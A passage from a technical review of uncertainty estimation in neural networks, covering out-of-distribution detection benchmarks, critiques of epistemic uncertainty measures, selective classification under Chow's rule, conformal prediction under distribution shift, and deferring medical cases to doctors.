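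The detector works only if the second feature exists, and training on cats and dogs does not push a network to keep information that separates dogs from lorries. Some newer methods therefore constrain the network so that different inputs stay apart. One constraint, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It is used with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If two inputs are 10 units apart and the limit is a factor of 0.5, the layer's outputs are at most 5 units apart, so after the addition the results are still between 5 and 15 units apart.

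Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses such a network and fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have a low probability under all the Gaussians. Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both methods need only one trained network.

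The constraint weakens with depth. With a factor of 0.5 per layer, the guaranteed minimum distance shrinks from 10 units to about 0.01 after ten layers. Distance between raw pixels is also a poor guide to meaning, since moving a striped cat slightly to one side can change most of the pixels.

### Detection scores in 2021 and 2026

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC and ensembles with two specialised detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and ODIN. ODIN changes each image slightly to help separate the confidence scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. For HMC and the ensemble, the score was the confidence of the averaged prediction. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

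| Foreign images | HMC | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |

Mahalanobis distance distinguished the house numbers from the training data almost perfectly, beating HMC by 11 points. Its lead shrank to 2.5 points on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more similar to the training data. HMC took 60 million passes over the training set, but it beat the ensemble only slightly on house numbers and by a negligible margin on CIFAR-100.

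A more recent and much broader comparison appears in *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library of uncertainty methods and tests 23 of them. The ImageNet tests used two collections of unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's photographs and two that look very different. One of the similar collections, NINCO, was built because earlier test sets contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. Its creators inspected all 5,879 images by hand to exclude such objects. The very different images were close-ups of textures and photographs of plants and animals.

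| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, very different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, very different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
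| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ten networks, credal score | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The benchmark includes no result for the Mahalanobis distance itself. DDU, the closest method tested, matched an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10, but on the similar ImageNet photographs it did much worse than a single network's plain confidence. So the large lead that distance-based detectors had in 2021 doesn't carry over to harder images. But the ImageNet test may understate what DDU and ensembles can do. The networks started from the same pretrained weights, so DDU's constraint was applied only after pretraining, and the ensemble's members differed only through the randomness of further training. SNGP's stretching limit was 6, and a limit above 1 doesn't guarantee any minimum distance.

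The last two rows use the same ten trained networks and differ only in the score. The ensemble's score is mutual information. The credal score is the difference between the highest and lowest possible entropy among all distributions in which each class's probability lies between the lowest and highest that any of the ten networks gives it. Switching to the credal score improved detection in all four columns and required no extra training.

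No method scored above 0.806 on the similar ImageNet photographs or above 0.828 on the very different ones. Even a much better detector can raise many false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 10 scans in 1,000 are foreign, and a detector flags 9 of them along with 10% of the 990 familiar scans. That makes 99 false alarms, so only one in twelve flagged scans is foreign.

The benchmark also measured how well each score predicts errors on familiar photographs, by averaging a network's accuracy as it declines to classify more of its least certain cases. On ImageNet, the Laplace approximation scored lower than the single network on this measure (0.916 compared with 0.927), although it was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ensemble was better at both, but took about 25 hours to train instead of 3.

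### Why exact Bayesian inference is no guarantee

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even the exact posterior need not be uncertain far from the data, so crude approximations may not fully explain the modest Bayesian scores. They give the example of a learner that considers only two functions, which differ everywhere. A few observations in one small region are enough to rule out one of them. The learner then has no epistemic uncertainty left, even where it has no data.

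Bayesian detection works only if the functions that remain plausible given the training data produce similar outputs on familiar inputs and different outputs on unfamiliar ones. This depends on the prior over functions, which follows from the network's architecture and the prior on its weights. D'Angelo and Henning studied this with infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes and so allow exact inference. With common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results.

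The output of a ReLU network without constant terms (biases) scales in proportion to its input, so an input ten times as large gives an output ten times as large. One noise-free observation therefore fixes the output along the line from zero through that input, however far out. In the corresponding Gaussian process, the correlation between two outputs depends on the angle between their inputs. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction and, with one hidden layer, 0.32 for inputs at right angles. A Gaussian process whose correlations fade with distance becomes more uncertain far from the training data, as people expect, and some unusual network designs come close to it.

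D'Angelo and Henning also describe a trade-off between generalisation and uncertainty on foreign inputs. Suppose a model is built on the assumption that electricity demand repeats every year. If the assumption is right, five years of data give good forecasts for the sixth, but the same assumption also makes the model confident about a year four decades away. An engineer could instead require high uncertainty on chosen inputs, but would have to specify them in advance, and foreign inputs are by definition unanticipated.

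### When detection is learnable at all

A detector usually learns only from familiar examples. No detector can separate foreign inputs from familiar ones that look exactly the same. Even when the two don't overlap, a finite sample doesn't show exactly where the familiar inputs end, and the foreign ones might begin just beyond that edge. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al., 2024) proves several impossibility theorems, but also finds that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical scenarios.

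*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results about whether OOD detection can be learned become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. The stricter definition, uniform learnability, requires one sample size that is large enough for every problem of a given kind. The weaker one, non-uniform learnability, requires only that each problem can eventually be solved with enough data, and the amount may differ between problems.

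Suppose there is always some gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a detector flags any input farther than a certain radius from every training example. If the radius shrinks slowly enough as examples accumulate, the detector eventually works for any gap. But narrower gaps need more examples, and the gap can be arbitrarily narrow, so no fixed number of examples is always enough. A hospital that doesn't know how closely next year's unfamiliar scans will resemble its own therefore can't tell whether it has collected enough data, and the positive results don't guarantee that its detector will work.

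### Whether detection is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty

The usual case for the test is that an input from a source the model has never seen is the clearest example of ignorance, so good estimates of epistemic uncertainty should be higher there. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that the best possible detector measures something else. By a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score separates two sources better than the ratio

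probability of the input under the foreign source ÷ its probability under the familiar source

If scans from the old scanner make up 500 per 1,000 at a new hospital and 5 per 1,000 in training, the ratio of the two rates is 100. This ratio doesn't depend on the true chance of a tumour or the network's estimate of it. With enough training data, the network would correct its estimate for cysts and its avoidable error would disappear, but the ratio would still be 100. Common measures such as mutual information are meant to estimate the avoidable error, which Paplhám and colleagues call regret.

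Measuring regret requires true probabilities, which the study approximated with people's votes. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The study ranked 14 methods by how well their epistemic scores identified regret, and again by how well they detected foreign images. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for foreign images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Chance variation can't explain this, because the regret rankings from two sets of training runs had a correlation of 0.93. On a collection of faces with guessed ages, the two rankings agreed better, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47. Changing the loss on CIFAR-10H also raised the correlation, to between 0.22 and 0.53.

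Defenders of detection can answer that these regret scores cover only familiar images. None of a pet classifier's labels is correct for a lorry, so regret can't measure how well a detector recognises such inputs. That seems right, and the narrower conclusion is that detection is useful, but a good detection score is weak evidence that a method identifies the familiar images it misjudges.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, draw a different conclusion from the same mismatch. They propose treating doubt about whether an input belongs to the training domain as a third kind of uncertainty, and estimating it by modelling how probable each input is. One of their arguments is that mutual information among M equally weighted networks can't exceed log₂ M bits (about 2.3 for five networks), however strange the input. When they showed five networks a mixture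 of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, mutual information was not systematically higher on the house numbers.

The cap only affects inputs on which the networks already disagree almost completely, so it matters less than it may seem. The experiment is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), who found in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that mutual information was the best of the measures they compared for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

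The proposal is hard to apply in practice because nobody can model the probability of images well. Generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones, partly because simple images tend to score higher. Aldomà and colleagues accept this and suggest approximations, such as estimating the probability of a network's features instead of the image's pixels. When they showed that the extra term helps, they used the true input probabilities, which no real system has.

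### Whether more data would remove it

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it with mutual information. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other. Suppose every coin toss in room A is fair, while in room B a hidden switch makes every toss land heads or every toss land tails, with equal odds. A model trained only on room A has to predict a toss in room B.

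Its uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is mutual information, because anyone who knew the switch's position would know the outcome. A million more tosses from room A would not reduce this uncertainty, but one toss from room B would remove it. Similarly, it takes a labelled photograph of a cat on a lawn to distinguish the two networks that label cats on sofas equally well. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would.

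Most researchers would probably answer that they only meant "reducible by some data". Young replies that reducibility then depends on which data one may collect, and that working systems assume the stricter version. Some systems respond to high uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source, and researchers validate estimates by checking that they fall as the training set grows. Young acknowledges that the idea isn't new, since some defenders of the distinction already require people to state what is allowed to change, but the proof shows that this requirement is necessary. A hospital with high epistemic uncertainty about children's scans, for example, gains little from another thousand scans of adults.

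Young also argues that ensemble disagreement doesn't track this uncertainty. In a noisy version of the two-room problem, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits, but disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, because all of them learned the same hedged answer. That answer is perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test would reveal the problem.

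This experiment assumes training across many versions of the problem, with the switch in either position, whereas an ordinary ensemble learns from one data set. Young analyses the ordinary case using a linear model with more weights than examples. In this model, the variance between runs grows with the square of the spread of the random starting weights, so doubling that spread quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty even though the data stay the same.

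### Sources of error that estimates leave out

*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) lists five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The chosen family of models may not contain the truth. Limited data and penalties such as weight decay may push every training run towards the same wrong answer. A different training sample or a different random start would have produced a different network. Finally, the inputs may change after training.

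The predictions of an ensemble's members differ mainly because the members start from different random weights. The method's designers dropped resampling of the training data because it made predictions worse, but this also removed a way to see how much the predictions depend on the sample. Other methods capture other sources of uncertainty, so estimates from different methods aren't comparable.

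Errors that all the networks share cause a worse distortion. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble to predict a curve that oscillates quickly in one region, where the data contain almost no noise. Every network smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so they disagreed little there and the epistemic estimate was low. The networks also estimated the noise, and those estimates included their own prediction errors. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction misses the curve by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. If a network reports all of this as noise, its users will conclude that more data wouldn't help, even though more data or a weaker penalty might remove nearly all of the error.

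Repeated human labels partly help, because regret measured against them includes shared errors. But few data sets have such labels, and they are useful for testing a method, not for correcting it on a new input.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, responds with a weaker, testable requirement. For example, one group might contain all scans on which two networks give tumour probabilities of 40% and 60%, and another all scans on which they give 10% and 90%. The average is 50% in both groups. The model is epistemically calibrated if outcomes match the average for every pattern of predictions, so tumours should appear in half of the scans in each group. An ordinary calibration test would merge the two groups, so it could miss errors in opposite directions.

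Hoarau calls this result complementary to the criticism, because shared error makes a complete estimate impossible but users can still check whether to trust the predictions they get. The check is useful, but it works with group averages. If both networks give 40% for the cysts, where the true chance is 10%, and for an equally large group where it is 70%, the model passes. Hoarau also proves that once a model meets the requirement, the spread of its predictions adds no information about the outcome beyond their average. Disagreement could then still help to decide what data to collect, but not to predict which of two answers with the same average is more likely to be wrong.

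## When a model should decline to answer

A confidence score or a measure of disagreement has no effect until someone decides what the system should do with it. The simplest response to a doubtful case is to abstain, or decline to answer, regardless of who or what handles the case next. Whether to abstain depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong or missing answer would do. Plain softmax confidence is surprisingly hard to improve on as a basis for this choice, but it can fail badly when the data change, and statistical guarantees based on it can also fail.

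### The threshold that the costs imply

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 4 units, and declining costs 1 unit because somebody then has to look at the case. If the chance of being right is p, answering costs 4 × (1 − p) on average. That is no more than the cost of declining when p is at least 75%. In general, a model should answer only if

probability of being right ≥ 1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error)

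Under Chow's rule, a model answers only if its probability of being right meets a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than declining. If an error is 20 times as bad as declining, the threshold is 95%. If an error is no worse than declining, the model should always answer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the approach to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. The test scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models follows the same rule. At their 75% threshold, a wrong answer scores 4 points below a right answer, and "I don't know" scores 1 point below it.

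The rule needs a small extension when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 20 for missing a disease, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for declining. The model should then answer "healthy" if the probability of disease is at most 5%, answer "diseased" if it is at least 50%, and decline otherwise.

Chow's rule uses the true chance of being right, but a system has only the model's confidence. Suppose again that an error carries a loss of 4 units and declining a loss of 1, and that a model's confidence is 90% on a group of cases where it is right 60% of the time. Since 90% is above the threshold of 75%, the model answers, for an average loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units per case instead of the 1 unit from declining. Underconfidence also increases the loss. If the model's confidence is 70% on cases where it is right 90% of the time, it declines and loses 1 unit per case, when answering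 would have lost an average of 0.4.

Miscalibration harms the decision to answer or decline only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. A model that reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time is badly overconfident, but answering is still the right choice if the threshold is below 80%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can make bad decisions about when to answer. Under Chow's rule, the earlier model that gave every answer 80% confidence would answer everything, including the unfamiliar cases, where it was right only 65% of the time. Its average loss on each unfamiliar case would be 1.4 units, which is more than the loss from declining. Mao describes a 2016 argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that thresholding a model's confidence is generally suboptimal unless the model is the best possible classifier. They proposed training a separate function to decide when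 to abstain.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 scans and gets 150 wrong. Sorting the scans by confidence and answering only the most confident ones might give these results, with the same costs of 4 and 1 as before:

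| Scans answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 2 | 1% | 808 |
| 400 | 40% | 8 | 2% | 632 |
| 600 | 60% | 24 | 4% | 496 |
| 800 | 80% | 64 | 8% | 456 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15% | 600 |

The option with the lowest total in the table, 456 units, is to answer 800 scans and defer the remaining 200. The network is right on 80% of the last 200 scans it answers, which is above the 75% threshold, but it would be right on only 57% of those it defers. Applying the threshold to the average accuracy would be a mistake. The network is right on 85% of all the scans, but answering every one would raise the total to 600 units.

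Researchers often summarise such a curve by the area under it, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The average risk across the five rows above is 6%. If the network's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the risk would be about 15% at every level.

With a perfect ranking, all 850 right answers would come before the first wrong one, so the risk would be zero up to a coverage of 85%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) analyses the gap between this ideal and real classifiers. The sources of the gap include poor ranking, a model too simple for the task, and aleatoric uncertainty, which no score can remove. If every scan were equally ambiguous, with an 85% chance that the best answer is right, no score could separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

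### Why better calibration may not catch more errors

The risk–coverage curve depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so any correction that changes the percentages but keeps the order does not change the curve.

When there are two classes, temperature scaling changes a network's confidences but not their order. Suppose three answers have confidences of 95%, 88% and 70%. A temperature of 2 turns these into 81%, 73% and 60%. With a threshold of 75%, the network answered the first two cases before scaling and answers only the first afterward. This moves it to a different point on the same curve of accuracy against the share of cases answered. The new point may be much better, but the network's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

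With more than two classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how a model's answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model with ten classes labels two photographs. On the first, the winning logit is 2 points ahead of a single serious rival, and on the second it is 4.5 points ahead of all nine others. The model's confidence is 88% on the first and 91% on the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 73% and 51%, because the correction raises the combined probability of nine weak rivals more than that of one strong rival. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap to the perfect ranking. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed it the most, because averaging reorders the cases.

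Some corrections to a model's confidences make it worse at choosing which questions to decline. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the confidences in a range with one number. The result may be well calibrated, but the system can then only choose at random within each range. Rounding causes a similar loss. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, noticed that computers often round very high softmax confidences to exactly 1. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers but 0.86 with the usual 32-bit ones.

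A company can also choose a cutoff without calibrating the model's scores. It ranks a set of labelled cases by score, finds the cutoff with the lowest total cost, and uses it from then on, whatever units the score is in. Calibrated probabilities become useful when costs vary from case to case, or when a person has to read the number.

### Elaborate scores against plain confidence

Since ranking matters, many researchers have designed scores to replace softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues point out that several fields were working on this problem but rarely compared their methods. Jaeger's group tested about a dozen scores on networks trained on six image collections. The tests covered familiar images, corrupted ones, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes.

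None of the published alternatives beat softmax confidence across this range. Either plain softmax confidence or its average over Monte Carlo dropout samples was best or close to best on everything except new classes. The table compares plain confidence with the Mahalanobis distance for Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-100. It shows selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

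| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted photographs | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance was better at finding photographs from CIFAR-10, but it did much worse on new subtypes. The network often gets unusual images of known classes right, so a system that declines everything unusual discards many correct answers.

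The comparison also explains why some earlier methods looked better than they were. A classifier's AUROC for detecting errors can rise when it makes extra mistakes that are easy to catch. ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its designers reported a higher AUROC for detecting errors than Monte Carlo dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate. When Jaeger and colleagues counted both accuracy and error detection, dropout had the lower average risk on CIFAR-100, 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet.

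Later work mostly agrees that no score consistently beats softmax confidence. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found this using a revised measure, which counts wrong answers as a share of all cases instead of only the answered ones. This gives less weight to the first few answers, where a single confident error can dominate the selective risk. In that study, dropout improved softmax confidence in most settings. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best throughout.

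Two recent papers report different results from combining confidence with a distance. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared five scores on clean test images. Softmax confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.923, and distance to the average features of the predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822. Adding this distance to confidence and entropy lowered their combined AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combined confidence with a different distance and matched or improved the ranking in 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift.

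The choice of distance probably accounts for much of this. Shin and Kim argue that an ordinary distance mostly repeats what softmax already measures, which is how well the features fit one class and not the others. They therefore remove the directions in which the features vary most and use the remaining ones to measure how far the new image is from correctly classified training images of the predicted class. They also tune the weight of each signal on clean images. Softmax confidence can get almost all the weight, so the combination unsurprisingly rarely does worse.

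The gains were small where confidence already ranked errors well. For two Vision Transformers with the same architecture, AUROC rose by 0.004 for the one whose confidence ranked errors less well and by 0.001 for the other. The gains were largest on natural distribution shifts, such as photographs chosen because other networks had misclassified them.

So there is little reason to replace softmax confidence, but some reason to add to it. Ensembles are the best-supported addition. They improved the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments and on ImageNet in the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Jaeger and colleagues didn't test ensembles.

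### Sending uncertain eye scans to a doctor

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested abstention on a realistic medical problem. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Experts grade scans from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The networks had to predict whether a scan was at grade 2 or above, the level at which a patient should see an eye specialist. They trained on 35,126 scans from the United States, about a fifth of them positive.

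The benchmark ranks the test scans by the entropy of the prediction, refers the most uncertain share to a doctor and measures accuracy on the rest. With two classes, entropy gives the same order as confidence. The Bayesian methods and ensembles therefore differ from a single network only in averaging several predictions first. Random referral would not change accuracy on the remaining scans on average.

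One test used 2,929 scans from India, which came from different patients and equipment and were noticeably noisier. The table shows the accuracy of five of the twelve methods on the scans that the network kept.

| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
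| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of three mean-field networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |

On American scans, referral worked well for all five methods. On Indian scans, it was nearly useless for the single network, which would make 138 errors on 1,000 scans. Referring its 500 least confident answers to doctors would leave 62 errors among the other 500, only 7 fewer than the 69 left by referring 500 at random. With the same number of referrals, the ensemble of mean-field networks would leave about 32.

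Monte Carlo dropout was the best single-network method in the United States but one of the weakest at choosing which cases to refer in India. The reverse was true of mean-field inference. A hospital that used American data to choose a method for India would probably have chosen badly.

The hospital would not have noticed the problem from the usual measure of diagnostic quality, the AUROC for disease, which is the chance that a diseased scan gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a healthy one. The single network's AUROC was higher on the Indian scans (0.92) than on the American ones (0.87). Nearly all the methods met the British health service's standard for automated screening on the Indian scans, but only those with Monte Carlo dropout met it on the American ones.

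The network was also typically more confident on the Indian scans than on the American ones, even though the Indian scans were unfamiliar. A random Indian scan had higher entropy than a random American one only 38% of the time. The benchmark fixes the share of scans to refer, but a clinic would more likely fix a confidence threshold. With a threshold chosen on American scans, the network might well have referred a smaller share of the Indian ones.

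Band and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that most methods' uncertainty estimates were no better than random referral in India. They base this on AUROC, which fell on the remaining scans as referral increased. At 50% referral, AUROC fell for nine of the twelve methods, but accuracy rose for all twelve. The two measures can diverge because the errors that remain are the confident ones. A diseased scan with a predicted probability of 2% ranks below most healthy scans, so a few such errors can lower AUROC even when there are fewer errors overall. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for Chow's rule if both kinds of error are equally bad. If a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm, the fall in AUROC matters more.

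In a second test, Band and colleagues changed the severity of the disease, training networks only on scans up to grade 2 and testing them on grades 3 and 4, which all need a specialist. Referral worked in this test. The single network's accuracy rose from 74% to 93% when it referred half of the scans, and to 99% when it referred 70%. With half of the scans referred, Monte Carlo dropout rose from 86% to over 99%, while the ensemble of three ordinary networks reached 90%, slightly below the single network. One variational method started at 52% and reached only 59%.

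Severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease, so the features the network had learned still applied, and it was unsure mainly where the signs were less clear. A change of camera or population can alter the features themselves. This explanation fits the results, though the benchmark doesn't test it.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

In India, the single network became less accurate when it referred more cases. The table implies that its 300 most confident answers out of 1,000 were right 85% of the time, while the next 200 were right 91% of the time. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) calls this an inversion zone, a range of confidence in which answers are more accurate than those given with higher confidence. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if there are no inversion zones, but it can if there are.

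The condition nearly restates the result, as Doku acknowledges, but engineers can check it on labelled data. Doku's experiments also suggest when confidence thresholds may fail. In one task, predicting people's film ratings, accuracy rose almost steadily with the threshold when uncertainty came from having few ratings for a user or a film, and the number of past ratings was a good enough confidence score. When the test ratings came from a later period, abstaining based on that number did no better than abstaining at random. A user with hundreds of old ratings may since have changed their taste, which the count can't reflect. Using disagreement among several models reduced the number of inversions but did not remove them all.

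### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

None of these methods promises a particular error rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, does give a promise, and it works with any classifier. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A common version works as follows:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training, for example 99 of them. This is the calibration set.
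2. For each case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, return every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If a photograph gets 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for fox, the set contains only "cat". If it gets 48%, 45% and 7%, the set contains "cat" and "dog". A system can answer when the set has one label and decline otherwise.

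The guarantee follows from counting. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even if the network is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a poor network produces large sets.

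The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for every group. If a tenth of the patients are children, the sets could contain the right label for 94% of adults and only 54% of children. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the answers a system gives if it declines whenever a set contains more than one label. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one label, and the other 400 contain several and always include the right one. The guarantee is then met if only 500 of the 600 single-label sets are right, an error rate of 17% on the answers the system gives.

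A different method limits selective risk directly. It counts the errors among the calibration cases that a threshold would accept and uses that count to compute an upper limit for the true error rate. If 59 accepted cases contain no errors, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one requires a stricter test. Gogulapati allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, which raises the minimum from 59 error-free cases to 171.

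With 250 calibration images, neither the distance score nor its combination with confidence and entropy could meet a 5% error target. With 1,000 images, the model could answer 85% of the test cases using entropy, with an actual error rate of 2%. Guaranteeing the 5% limit left the margin between 2% and 5% unused.

### What distribution shift does to the guarantee

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. If a new scanner makes the network less sure of the right labels, their scores rise, and a new case's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. The sets might then contain the right label 70% of the time instead of 90%. Users couldn't detect this from the output, because they don't know the right labels.

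Jaeger and colleagues showed how a guarantee of this kind fails. They chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 to keep selective risk below 15%. The risk stayed below that limit on new photographs from the same source, but exceeded it when they corrupted the photographs, and kept rising as the corruption grew more severe. Stricter statistical settings delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under some shifts. It weights each calibration case by how common such inputs are in the new setting divided by how common they were in the old one. Suppose the calibration set has 80 adults and 20 children, while the new hospital's patients are 20% adults and 80% children, and the groups are otherwise unchanged. Each adult gets a weight of 0.25 and each child a weight of 4. The cutoff is the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the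 new case's own weight in the total. The 20 children carry 80% of the calibration weight, so the estimated cutoff is only about as precise as one from 31 equally weighted cases.

Weighting the calibration examples works only under three conditions. Someone has to know the weights or estimate them well, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, so a given scan must mean the same diagnosis in both hospitals. And the calibration set must contain every kind of input that occurs in the new setting, because weighting can't make up for a missing group, such as children.

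The last condition is especially hard to meet with images. If a classifier can tell with certainty which hospital each scan came from, the two sets of scans don't overlap, and every calibration case has a weight of zero. A new make of scanner could easily cause this, even if doctors hardly notice the difference.

Labelling some cases from the new setting is more reliable. With 99 labelled scans from the new hospital, the ordinary conformal procedure works there again. Band and colleagues also found that choosing training settings with a small set of Indian scans, without training on them, improved both accuracy and the choice of which cases to refer. If conditions keep changing, the hospital has to keep collecting labels, and some versions of conformal prediction adjust the cutoff as new labels arrive. However, a new cutoff can't make the network's confidence separate its right answers from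 its wrong ones. If the confidence no longer does so, the procedure still meets its guarantee by returning larger sets, and the system has to decline most cases.

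## When a model should hand a decision to a person

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case that a model declines. But the person who then decides those cases is better at some than at others. Deferral therefore depends on two estimates, the model's chance of being right and the person's. A model should hand over a case only if the person is likely to do better, and by enough to justify the time they spend on it.

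### When doubtful cases should stay with the model

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. If it can decline to answer, it will pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 lesions to classify, and the model's confidence matches its accuracy in every group.

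| Lesions | Number | Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy | Effect of handing them over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pigment | 200 | 60% | 50% | 20 more errors |
| Under a nail | 200 | 75% | 95% | 40 fewer errors |
| Ordinary | 600 | 95% | 96% | 6 fewer errors |

The model alone would get 840 lesions right, and the doctor alone would get 866. If the doctor has time for only 200 and takes the ones the model is least confident about, the total correct falls to 820, worse than either alone. If the doctor takes the lesions under nails instead, the total rises to 880. Better calibration wouldn't help, because this model is already calibrated.

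If all errors are equally bad, the model should hand over a case when

person's chance of being right − model's chance of being right > cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error

If an error counts as 20 units of loss and the doctor's time as 1 unit, the model should hand over a group of lesions only when the doctor is more than 5 percentage points more accurate on it. Only the lesions under nails meet that condition. If an error counts as 4 units, the doctor has to be more than 25 points more accurate, so the model should decide every case itself. Under Chow's rule, the model would hand over the lesions without pigment in both situations.

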